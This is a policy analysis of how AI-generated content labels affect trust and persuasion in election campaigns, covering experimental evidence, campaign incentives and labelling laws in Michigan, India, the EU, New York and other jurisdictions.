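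Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived accuracy. Their label described the author as an *expert* AI model, which may have offset the distrust, and they had fewer than half as many participants. Labels probably do reduce perceived accuracy slightly, but rewording the label might have an effect at least as large.

Images seem to follow the same pattern. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarizes a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which AI labels made people less likely to believe claims that came with generated images, whether the claims were true or false. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* suggests this happens because people confuse whether a picture is authentic with whether the claim beside it is true. A label on the Tamil dub could cause the same confusion.

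### Changing an attitude or a vote

The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling them as AI-written changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though almost everybody who saw the AI label believed it. Older participants may be an exception, since they responded about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human-expert label.

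Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a similar result with live conversations. In late July 2026, each participant exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw the AI label.

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if a label had no effect. It cannot show that the label has no effect, because a small or noisy study will often produce unsurprising data even when the label matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the label makes no meaningful difference. Before collecting data, they set 3.7 points in either direction as the smallest difference they would treat as meaningful. Two separate tests then ruled out a fall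 at least that large and a rise at least that large.

The same result can be read from a confidence interval. After allowing for differences between the policies, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which lies entirely inside the limits:

$$-3.7 < -1.97 \quad \text{and} \quad 2.08 < 3.7$$

The interval is 90 percent rather than the more familiar 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent risk of error. The 3.7-point limit was a choice, and a strategist in a tight race might care about a smaller effect. But the interval is narrower than the limits and includes effects of at most about two points.

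A more detailed disclosure did reduce persuasion. A third group saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue, its method and an order to conceal its goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points. The design cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose might put off people who would not mind an open attempt to persuade them.

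Voters already know that a campaign advertisement is meant to win their vote, so disclosing that purpose would probably make little difference for the dubbed speech. It could matter more for a call that sounds like a friendly greeting, or for a recreation of a dead father speaking words written by his daughter's staff.

Warnings about flattery also had little effect in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. A stronger banner, adding that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", made people trust the chatbot slightly less but left them just as convinced that they were right. A call that greets a voter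 by name is also a kind of flattery, which the voter may enjoy even knowing that software made the call.

Earlier findings were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a controlled experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them, and other work in which disclosure made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. The studies by Gallegos and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr both suggest that labels have an effect close to zero for factual arguments about policy.

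Very few of these studies measure anything close to voting. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), 443 participants encountered fabricated political scandals as homemade deepfake videos, synthetic audio or text. In some cases the deepfakes cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent, but they were not consistently more effective than text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers had explained the deception. A full explanation afterwards may prevent lasting effects that a one-line warning beforehand cannot.

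A label may not repair all the damage a deepfake does. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which viewers largely doubted the deepfakes and fact-checks corrected the false claims, but the politicians' reputations still suffered.

### How far the results carry over to a candidate's own clone

The results for policy arguments apply fairly well to the dubbed speech. An argument about water supply is as good or bad in Tamil as in Hindi, and the candidate is still responsible for it when the dub is labelled. A clearly labelled dub would probably persuade about as well as an unlabelled one. But a dub can also attract voters by making it seem that the candidate has learned their language. The label is supposed to remove that attraction, and none of these experiments measured anything like it.

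Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's findings carry over badly to phone calls that use cloned voices. Between 98 and 99 percent of their participants knew that they were talking to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label, so it is no surprise that the label changed nothing. The voters who thanked party offices for iToConnect's calls did not know that they had heard a clone, so a notice could have a much larger effect on them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their results do not settle whether labels help when people would not otherwise know who or what made the content.

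The experiments on hostile deepfakes are the better guide to the father's video, because his endorsement contains almost no argument and its force comes from who appears to be giving it. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants still relied on a confession they knew was fake, and voters may likewise rely on an endorsement they know he never gave. But the people in those experiments had never heard of the official or the influencer, while many voters have opinions about a former chief minister and know whom he supported. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a deepfake contradicts what people know about a well-known person. By the same reasoning, a label may have the least effect when the invented endorsement is plausible, as a father's endorsement of his daughter usually is.

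According to *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), labels help most with viewers who dislike the person on screen, but campaigns send AI clones of their own candidates largely to supporters.

Most of these label experiments recruited people in the United States or Britain, usually for pay. Spearing and colleagues displayed their warning on its own for at least five seconds, which few WhatsApp users would tolerate. Shukla, who reported on the Indian suppliers in 2024, doubted that viewers there understood the notices at all. For a rule-maker in Tamil Nadu, the figures are best read as estimates of what a label can do once somebody has seen and understood it. The effect across an electorate is likely to be smaller, because some voters will miss the label or not understand it.

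### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments shows voters a realistic clone that a candidate made of herself, with and without a label, and then measures all four outcomes. *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (Rojas-Constain, 2024) is one of the few tests to use a harmless AI video, but it tested a prompt rather than a label. Asking 525 Colombians to think about accuracy did not significantly reduce their willingness to share the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) separates self-promotional deepfakes from attacks, but it asks for opinions about the practice. Whether a label makes voters think less of the candidate who uses it is a separate question.

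For the dubbed speech, the experiment could randomly assign Tamil-speaking voters to one of four versions:

1. the dub with no label;
2. the dub with "AI-generated";
3. the dub with "She gave this speech in Hindi. AI translated it";
4. the original Hindi recording with Tamil subtitles.

Researchers would ask participants whether they saw a notice, whether any of the sound was synthetic, whether the candidate speaks Tamil, whether she really made the main promise in the speech, and whether they would vote for her. The subtitled version shows what people believe when nothing misleads them. A label works if it brings answers about Tamil close to those of the subtitled group without reducing belief in the promise. The second version might well reduce that belief while the third does not, and no existing study could have revealed the difference.

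This would not be an expensive experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. If the label's effect were as small as the 0.14 that Wittenberg and colleagues found for "AI-Generated", that means about 800 in each group and 3,200 in all, fewer than Wang and colleagues surveyed.

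Testing a label on a phone call requires a different method from an online survey, because people answering a survey are already paying attention. Researchers could recruit voters who agree to receive political calls during a certain month and send each of them the cloned greeting, the same greeting with a spoken notice at the start, or an ordinary recording by the candidate. The next day, a human interviewer would call and ask who had phoned and what they had wanted. A party could instead compare vote shares across polling stations, but this would not show whether anybody still thought the candidate had phoned them herself.

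The important question to ask viewers of the father's video is whether he ever said that he supported his daughter. Researchers should ask it both immediately and a week later, because by then some viewers may remember the endorsement but have forgotten the label.

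## What a label costs the candidate and does to unlabelled content

A candidate deciding whether to label her dubbed speech has to consider what voters will think of her for using AI. Her decision also affects other people's videos, because labelling some clips changes how viewers judge unlabelled ones.

### The New York University experiment

In 2024 Scott Brennen of New York University's Center on Technology Policy and three co-authors tested the labels that American states require on campaign ads. More than 1,000 people took part, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which draws on the Washington Post's report. Each participant saw two ads for invented candidates for county commission. The ads carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or no label, and the candidate seemed to be a Republican, a Democrat or someone with no clear party.

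Brennen quoted both labels in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Michigan's label says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows things nobody said or did, but it doesn't mention AI. Florida's mentions generative AI but not manipulation. Participants who saw Michigan's label, or no label, mostly guessed that the makers had used ordinary video editing.

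Participants found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried a label, whether the use of AI was harmless or deceptive. Brennen called the effects "pretty small" in the interview but gave no figures, and he attributed their size partly to the many viewers who never noticed the label. Suppose that 30 percent of viewers notice a label and the average rating falls by one point. If the label cannot affect people who miss it, the rating among those who notice it must have fallen by more than three points. A rule that makes labels easier to see would therefore lower candidates' average ratings further, even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

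Ratings fell when people rated candidates of their own party or of no party. Ratings of the other party's candidates barely changed, probably because they were already low. This matters for clones of candidates, because campaigns send them largely to their own supporters. Brennen pointed out that ads rarely change whom people vote for but can affect turnout and donations, which depend on those supporters.

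When an attack ad had no label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label significantly lowered the attacker's rating but left the target's unchanged. A candidate who depicts a rival in a labelled AI attack ad may therefore mainly damage their own standing.

Participants in both parties nevertheless wanted labels on every use of AI in political ads, however innocuous. Their least favorite policy was requiring labels only on deceptive uses, which most states with such laws had chosen.

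The candidates were invented, so participants knew almost nothing else about them. A label probably does less harm to a candidate whom voters have known for twenty years. The effect may also have weakened as labels became familiar. Twenty states had labelling laws when Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* covered the experiment, and 31 had them by June 2026.

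### The consultants' study

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) represents professionals who make campaign ads. Its foundation produced a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor promotes himself and criticizes his opponent. One version used no AI, and the other used the same script but with the candidate's voice and facial expressions generated by AI, making it a reasonable stand-in for an ad in which a candidate clones himself. Different groups watched each version with and without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

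Approval dropped sharply as soon as the notice appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers also paid closer attention to the ad and became more sceptical of it. Larger type reduced trust further, but many viewers missed the notice in small type. People familiar with the technology reacted less strongly than others.

The notice reduced trust even in the version made without AI. The word "manipulated" and the mention of AI were enough to make viewers of that ad suspicious, since they were not reacting to a flawed clone or to anything the candidate had done. A platform that wrongly labels a genuine speech could therefore reduce support for the candidate.

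The AAPC, which sponsored the study, has an interest in this result. Julie Sweet, its director of advocacy, presented the findings as a message to policymakers. The association had already told members in AAPC's *October 17, 2024 Advocacy News* (2024) that labelling requirements might limit the impact of AI ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that in the association's 2026 survey, 59 percent of consultants used AI at least weekly, but only 15 percent saw generating creative content as a valuable use. Labels on ads therefore affect a smaller part of consultants' AI work than the 59 percent suggests.

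AAPC advertised *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026) as the first controlled study led by practitioners. Neither its announcement nor Campaigns & Elections gives the number of participants or the size of the drop, so the study is better evidence that a penalty exists than of how large it is. The study also compared a notice only with no notice. Some viewers might react badly to any text that interrupts an ad, and testing an unrelated notice in the same position would have shown how many.

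The New York researchers also found a penalty, which makes it harder to dismiss the AAPC result as a product of the sponsor's interest. But the two groups are connected. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a partnership in which the AAPC and two NYU centres, including Brennen's, built an archive of political AI content.

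### Disclosing it and being found out

Workplace research suggests that people trust someone less for disclosing the use of AI, and less still if somebody else exposes it. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. A positive view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly. According to LeeYouk, disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or compulsory, so a candidate probably cannot avoid the loss by explaining that the law required the label.

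Schilke and Reimann think one cause is an expectation of human effort. If so, the penalty should be larger when more of a message's value comes from effort. Few voters expect a Hindi-speaking candidate to learn Tamil for one speech, and a good translation is useful to them regardless. A phone call that greets a voter by name is valuable mainly because the candidate seems to have taken the trouble to make it, so the label would probably hurt her more there.

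Voters may be more forgiving of a party than employers are of a colleague. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* reports an experiment with 4,451 American Democrats, Republicans and independents in June 2024. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by one party's candidates, and a control group read nothing. People who read about their own party's conduct were more likely to see it as a violation of norms, but they did not rate the party any lower. Neither did independents, and equivalence tests ruled out any substantial change. But participants read short descriptions instead of seeing the fakes, and they rated only parties, so an accusation could still damage an individual candidate.

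Disapproval extends to flattering deepfakes. In a separate survey of 1,199 Americans, 72 percent worried about campaigns using undeclared deepfakes to promote their own side, the same share as for deepfakes attacking an opponent. Fifty-six percent worried about deepfakes described as benign.

### When leaving out the label pays

A campaign that labels its clone pays a cost for certain. A campaign that omits the label pays only if somebody catches it. Let $c$ be the support that a label costs, $p$ the chance that somebody catches an unlabelled clone, and $S$ the support that the campaign then loses through the sanction. Labelling is the better choice on average when

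$$pS > c, \quad \text{or} \quad S > \frac{c}{p}.$$

In an invented example where a label loses the candidate 3 points and an unlabelled clone is caught 1 time in 10, a sanction must be worth more than $3 / 0.1 = 30$ points to deter leaving the label off. Few penalties short of losing the seat come near that. If the chance of being caught rises to 1 in 2, a sanction worth just over 6 points is enough. If the label loses the candidate only half a point, which may be closer to Brennen's "pretty small", a sanction worth just over 5 points is enough even when 1 in 10 clones is caught.

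This calculation leaves out the option of not using a clone. In the table below, a clone without a label would gain the campaign either 5 or 2 points. The label still subtracts 3 points, and the chance of discovery is 1 in 10, as before.

| Choice | Clone worth 5 points | Clone worth 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| No clone | 0 | 0 |
| Clone with a label | +2 | −1 |
| Clone without a label, sanction of 10 points | +4 | +1 |
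| Clone without a label, sanction of 40 points | +1 | −2 |

With a sanction of 10 points, omitting the label is still the best choice in both columns. With a sanction of 40, the campaign labels the more valuable clone and drops the other, which is worth 2 points. No sanction would make it label that second clone, because the label loses more points than the clone gains. The rule has removed something useful if those 2 points came from Tamil speakers understanding a speech for the first time, but it has worked as intended if they came from voters who believed the candidate had phoned them.

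Legal penalties are also hard to measure in points of support. A rich campaign can pay a fine more easily than a poor one, and an order to take down a video may not hurt the campaign if most of the video's audience has already seen it. Timing also matters, because if voters' anger is the sanction and half of all discoveries come after polling day, the chance of discovery before the vote falls to 1 in 20 and the required sanction doubles to 60 points.

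Repeated use has the opposite effect. Suppose that a campaign releases ten unlabelled clips and each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of discovery. The chance that somebody catches at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Suppose voters penalize a candidate once for using AI, however many labels they see, and the sanction also applies once. The sanction then needs to be worth only about 4.6 points. A large campaign therefore has more reason to label than a local candidate with a single video.

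The formula also assumes that campaigns care only about the average result. A candidate who is ten points behind has little to lose by using an unlabelled clone, while a front-runner may avoid even a small risk of scandal. Many candidates will also follow a rule simply because it is the law or because their supplier insists.

Discovering an apparently unlabelled ad rarely settles whether it broke the rules. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican gubernatorial campaign's AI ad for allegedly lacking the required label, and the Republican replied that the ad was satire. Supporters of each side can believe whichever account they prefer until officials decide, which may not happen before the vote.

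Part of the harm from a campaign's deception falls on people outside the campaign. In another experiment from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 38 percent of Americans who read about deceptive campaign uses of AI supported an immediate halt to developing powerful AI, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing. A party that deceives voters with a clone does not itself bear the harm from that reaction or from the effect on honest candidates.

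### Clips without a label

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts. Half had AI-generated images and half had images made by people, and half of each kind made a true claim. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. A third group saw some labels in the wrong places.

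Labels helped with the false claims they were meant for, those that came with AI images. The estimated chance of correctly rejecting such a claim was 84.9 percent with a label and 82.1 percent without one. But participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding what was true.

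To measure the overall result, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a standard index of how well people tell two things apart. If $H$ is the share of true claims that someone believes, $F$ the share of false claims that the person believes, and $z$ the function that converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, the index is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

A score of zero means that the person cannot tell true from false. The control group averaged 0.47 and the groups that saw labels averaged 0.41. Someone with no general tendency to believe or disbelieve would be right about 59 percent of the time with the first score and 58 percent with the second. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the labels did not help people tell true posts from false ones overall.

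Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, used a design closer to real platforms, where some AI content carries a label and some does not. Their 877 German participants saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with photographs and six with AI-generated images, and rated whether the events shown had really happened. In the groups that saw labels, three of the AI images carried one. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of the unlabelled posts by 0.057, about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same pattern from two experiments with a combined 11,044 respondents.

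This spillover is partly harmless. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a clear increase only for real photographs, which people should believe. The increase for unlabelled AI images was about half as large and not statistically significant, although the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of how many AI images must carry labels for the labels to do more good than harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered the rating of an AI image by 0.091, and seeing labels raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019. If $f$ is the share of AI images with a label, the two effects cancel out when

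$$0.091f = 0.019(1-f),$$

which gives an $f$ of about 17 percent. Below that, labels would increase belief in AI images on average. This assumes that the spillover stays the same when labels are rare, which probably overstates it. LeeYouk cites an audit in which platforms had labelled 33 percent of deepfakes, comfortably above the threshold.

However, the average does not show who leaves the label off. A candidate who labels her Tamil dub lowers her own credibility a little and may raise that of a rival's unlabelled clone in the same feed. The rival benefits without losing credibility himself, and the benefit grows as more of his competitors comply. The incentive calculation above omits this effect, which makes breaking the rule slightly more attractive.

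Viewers can also misread a missing label when nobody has broken a rule. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, posted AI videos without labels. FiftyPlusOne notes that California law does not require a label on material that is not meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters. Axios describes his ads as cartoonish, so few viewers can have mistaken them for real footage. But the same exemption could cover a realistic AI crowd scene, and a viewer who is used to labels may take it for a photograph.

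### True content with a label

The false beliefs a label encourages matter most when a candidate uses AI to say something accurate. Lin and Zhang tested labels on science posts with 433 readers and found that a label made correct information less credible and false information more credible. Their posts were text, and readers' assumptions about AI and science may not apply to election promises. Even so, their experiment and the image experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues both suggest that labels disadvantage truthful speakers.

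Rivals could do further damage by sharing a promise from the Tamil dub alongside its "AI-generated" label. The candidate could reply by posting the original Hindi recording of her speech. The father's video has no original recording, and viewers who inferred from its label that he never said those words would be right.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that AI can fabricate convincing recordings, someone caught in a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". It helps dishonest people, such as the client who asked Jadoun to make a real recording look fake.

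Accusations of this kind can work for long enough to matter. Marquart tested them in a two-wave experiment, with 788 participants in the second wave. Calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation made it less credible, and the effect lasted three days, which can be most of what remains of a campaign. The accusation also worked when it came some time after the video. Participants found the milder word, "misinformation", more believable than "disinformation". The accusations did not change participants' views on the policy discussed in the video, but a candidate filmed taking a bribe needs only to create doubt about the recording.

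The AAPC study and the experiments on warnings before confession videos both suggest that a notice can make people distrust genuine footage, so a politician could try to discredit a real recording of himself by attaching an AI label to it. Even correct labelling doesn't remove suspicion. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues labelled every AI image shown to one group, 67 percent of that group still said they had noticed AI images without labels. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but those participants were evidently ready to believe that the system had missed something.

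Authorized clones make it more plausible for a candidate to claim that a genuine recording is fake, but consistent labelling limits that excuse. If she has labelled every clone, she cannot dismiss an unlabelled recording as one of her own campaign's synthetic clips, and to disown it she has to claim that an enemy made it. A log of approved files would show whether her campaign authorized a particular clip, but not whether an unlisted recording was genuine, because a hostile deepfake would be missing from the log too.

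### A fair verdict or a tax on honesty

Engadget read the New York result as a fair response by voters to politicians who use AI to mislead them. Voters may also reasonably dislike AI in campaigns when it misleads nobody, as they may dislike negative advertising. They might think a candidate should speak for herself, or object to actors and sound engineers losing work. On this view, the label gives voters information they want, and the lost support is a result of the candidate's own choice. The wish for labels on harmless uses supports this view, since people rarely ask for information they consider irrelevant.

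Campaign consultants think disclosure penalizes honest candidates. Sweet told Campaigns & Elections that it carries "a penalty on trust and credibility and believability". Two findings support her. The penalty in New York applied to harmless as well as deceptive uses, so voters were not punishing only candidates who had tried to fool them. And the drop for the ad made without AI cannot have been a reaction to the candidate's use of AI.

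The penalty looks fair for a labelled attack ad that puts invented words in an opponent's mouth, but unfair for a faithful translation of a speech, because voters learn more about the candidate's promises than they would have without the software.

Even when voters are entitled to mark a candidate down for using AI, the penalty falls only on candidates who disclose it. A candidate who hides the same practice keeps his support and may gain some extra credibility from other people's labels. Exempting harmless uses from labels would protect candidates who openly use AI for translation, but it would also deny voters information that most of them say they want. Catching more of the candidates who omit labels would address the unfairness directly, because the penalty would no longer fall only on those who admit using AI.

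## Deciding which content must be labelled

A label can reduce trust, and whether a candidate must use one depends on the rule's trigger, the legal test for which content must be labelled. Lawmakers have used four kinds of trigger: any use of AI, a realistic depiction of a person or event, an intent or tendency to deceive, and a lack of consent from the person depicted. Many laws combine them.

### Any use of AI

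Since February 2024, the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* has required a notice on any paid political advertisement containing an image, audio or video generated "in whole or substantially" with AI. Satire and parody are exempt. The requirement applies whether or not the ad could deceive or harm anyone, and whether or not the person shown agreed to it, so a candidate who clones her own voice for a paid ad must label it. Michigan's *2023 PA 0263* (2023) sets a similar requirement for prerecorded phone messages.

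Campaigns can apply this test easily because they know whether they used AI and don't have to predict how viewers will react. But under Michigan's wording, a single generated image triggers a notice that the *advertisement* was "generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence". An ad with 28 seconds of a genuine speech and two seconds of a generated sunset would have to carry this notice, which would be false about most of what viewers see. In the political consultants' study, a similar notice reduced trust in an ad made without any AI.

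Tennessee went further in March 2026 with a law that covers political advertisements made "entirely or partially" with generative AI, according to State and Federal Communications (2026), a firm that tracks lobbying and campaign rules. Read literally, that includes an ad in which only the background music is generated. California's AB 2355 sets a higher threshold. Its required notice, quoted in WashU Law's *Political Media*, refers to ads "generated or substantially altered" using AI.

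### A realistic depiction of a person or event

The Indian government notified its amendments to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They apply to "synthetically generated information". According to the law firm Freshfields, which quotes the rules, this means audio or video that someone has created or altered by computer so that it appears real, and that depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The definition excludes AI-written text. It does not depend on consent or motive, so it covers a politician's approved clone as well as a hostile deepfake.

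The government had published a broader draft in October 2025 and then narrowed it to leave out routine and good-faith uses, according to Mondaq. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exclusions in the final version:

- good-faith editing and technical correction, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression;
- making documents, presentations and teaching materials that do not result in false records;
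- using a computer solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or discoverability, without altering the substance.

The ministry also says in its FAQ, as reported by Outlook Money, that routine edits are exempt only if they do not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent" the substance, context or meaning of the original. The same software can therefore produce both exempt and non-exempt clips. For example, removing wind noise from a rally recording is exempt, but removing the crowd's booing probably isn't.

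The translation exclusion is the hardest for campaigns to apply. It clearly exempts subtitles and voiceovers in a stock voice like the ones in Prime Minister Modi's app. A party could argue that it also exempts a dub in the candidate's cloned voice, because her promises are the same in both languages. The word "solely" in the exclusion counts against that argument. A stock voice would convey the translation just as well, so the clone must also serve another purpose, making her sound as if she speaks Tamil. Until a court or the ministry settles the question, campaigns should assume that the rules apply to a cloned dub.

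In the European Union, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required labels on "deep fakes" since 2 August 2026. A deep fake is an image, recording or video made or manipulated with AI that resembles an existing person, thing, place or event and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, the duty to label would apply whatever the deployer's intention. European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* reports that the final version, published on 20 July 2026, also covers digital replicas and people who could plausibly exist. A candidate's realistic clone of herself is therefore a deep fake in EU law, even though she approved it.

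The exceptions for translation and human-reviewed text do not remove this duty for a cloned dub. The law firm William Fry notes that translation falls outside the *machine-readable* marking that the AI Act requires from companies that provide generative systems. The visible label is a separate duty, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list no translation exception for it. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility, but that exception covers only text. A campaign can therefore publish an AI-written press release without a label if it meets those conditions, but must label a cloned dub however carefully staff check it.

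The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission has also published a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting the duties, which it describes in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires notices that identify an ad as political and state who paid for it and which election it concerns. It requires disclosure of AI when an AI system helps choose or reach the audience, but not when AI made the ad. A paid ad with a cloned candidate therefore needs both a sponsor notice and an Article 50(4) label. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU when the regulation took effect, so the AI Act's duty, which also covers unpaid posts, probably affects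 more campaign material there.

New York's law requires a campaign that knowingly distributes "materially deceptive media" in a political communication to disclose it, even if the person depicted is the campaign's own candidate. Under the text published by FindLaw, the media must be "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person", show something that didn't happen or that someone has significantly altered, and be made with software or other technological means. The law doesn't require proof that anyone was deceived or that the campaign meant to deceive.

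The words "or audibly" matter because a clip can combine an obviously artificial picture with a convincing voice. In May 2026 Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor posted a cartoon in the style of *South Park* in which Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani, their voices recreated with AI, defend high energy prices at an angry town hall. The campaign called the video satire, which New York exempts, and added a "Made with AI" tag after a reporter asked about it. The election lawyer Sarah Steiner told City & State (*Hochul said what???*, 2026) that an average viewer could reasonably take the audio for real. No judge has decided whether a cartoon with realistic voices counts as satire under this law.

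### An intent or tendency to deceive

Michigan has a second law, which the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024) summarizes as covering materially deceptive media "intended to harm a candidate and deceive voters". This law is the source of the "manipulated by technical means" label that the New York University researchers tested. A Michigan candidate who appears as an AI clone of herself to promote her own policies would use the plainer notice about AI. Some ads carry both notices. In a 2026 ad described by Bridge Michigan, an AI-generated version of Attorney General Dana Nessel recites wording from each.

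A labelling rule triggered by harm to a candidate usually doesn't cover candidate-authorized material, because a campaign clones its candidate to help her. The rule might still apply if the clone attacks a rival, since nothing in the summary limits the harm to the candidate depicted.

Louisiana sets different conditions for requiring disclosure in ads and calls. A law from June 2026 requires warnings on certain ads that depict candidates saying or doing something that never happened, but it excludes candidates for federal office. A law from May 2026 requires any campaign call that uses AI to reproduce a public figure's voice to disclose this at the beginning, the Kansas Press Association reports. A candidate who phones voters in her own cloned voice must comply with the call law, whatever her intentions. The stricter test for calls makes sense, because listeners have no picture to examine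 and may take the voice as proof of who is calling.

Maryland's ban on certain deepfakes shows how much a deception test can require. The state must prove that someone knowingly or recklessly created, used or spread the deepfake to produce materially false information, with a purpose such as influencing a vote. It must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define harm, and misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically break it. Prosecutors can investigate these questions after an election, but a campaign deciding whether to label a video before release would have to judge its own motives, and few campaigns would conclude that they intended to deceive.

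A test based on the likely effect on viewers, like the one in the ECI's clause on impersonation, avoids the problem of motive. It covers a clone the candidate authorized only if the rule counts a mistake about who is speaking, or in what language, as deception. If only false statements about policy count, iToConnect's 20 million calls would need no label, because the politicians' promises could have been accurate.

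### A lack of consent

According to another summary by the Montana Legislature, Indiana requires a notice on fabricated media "created without consent" that presents a materially inaccurate depiction and that a reasonable person could not recognize as altered. A candidate who clones herself has consented, so she needs no label, even if voters believe the clone is real. Minnesota's ban also applies only when the depicted person has not consented and the intent is to harm the candidate or influence the election, according to WashU Law.

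A ban on impersonation protects the person depicted, so it is sensible to apply it only when that person has not consented. That condition makes much less sense for labels, which exist for voters. A New York State Assembly bill, *An Act to amend the election law* (2026), treated the two separately. It would have kept the existing labelling duty for everyone and added a ban on distributing materially deceptive media during the election season without the depicted person's express written consent. The bill failed in June 2026, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

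Under New York's current law, consent affects only who can sue. A depicted candidate can ask a court to stop distribution of unlabelled media published without her consent. Campaigns must also label authorized clones, but the only person with this right to sue is the candidate, who approved the clone and wants voters to see it.

### Who has to attach the label

A rule that defines the right content can still miss much of it if it places the labelling duty on the wrong people. The IT Rules place this duty on online services. SCC Online (2026) explains that before a post goes live, large social media platforms must ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic, verify the answer, and label the post if it is. These platforms also must not let users remove the label or the embedded metadata. Services that generate synthetic content have a separate duty to prominently label whatever they lawfully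 produce, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates.

The declaration requires the campaign to state in advance whether a clip is synthetic, and a false statement is harder to explain away later than a missing label. But it covers only uploaded content, so it misses phone calls, and a platform cannot check a video inside an encrypted WhatsApp message. The ECI's labelling instructions fill part of this gap because they apply to the parties themselves.

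In the EU, the labelling duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organization that decides whether and how to use an AI system. Platforms that only carry the content are not deployers, and neither is a company that commissions an advertisement but leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. A party that orders a voice clone of its leader has made that decision itself, so it is probably a deployer even if a supplier runs the software. A party that asks an agency for "a film about the leader" and receives one that uses a clone has a better argument that the agency is responsible.

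Reposting creates a larger gap. The European Commission says that people who only share others' content are not deployers, and the Act excludes purely personal, non-professional use. If a fan makes a realistic clone of a candidate at home and the candidate's campaign shares it, the Act may not require either of them to label it. Michigan's duty applies to whoever "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" an ad, so it doesn't cover later sharing either. New York's duty applies to any campaign that "distributes or publishes" the media knowing what it is, which would cover a repost that counts as a political communication.

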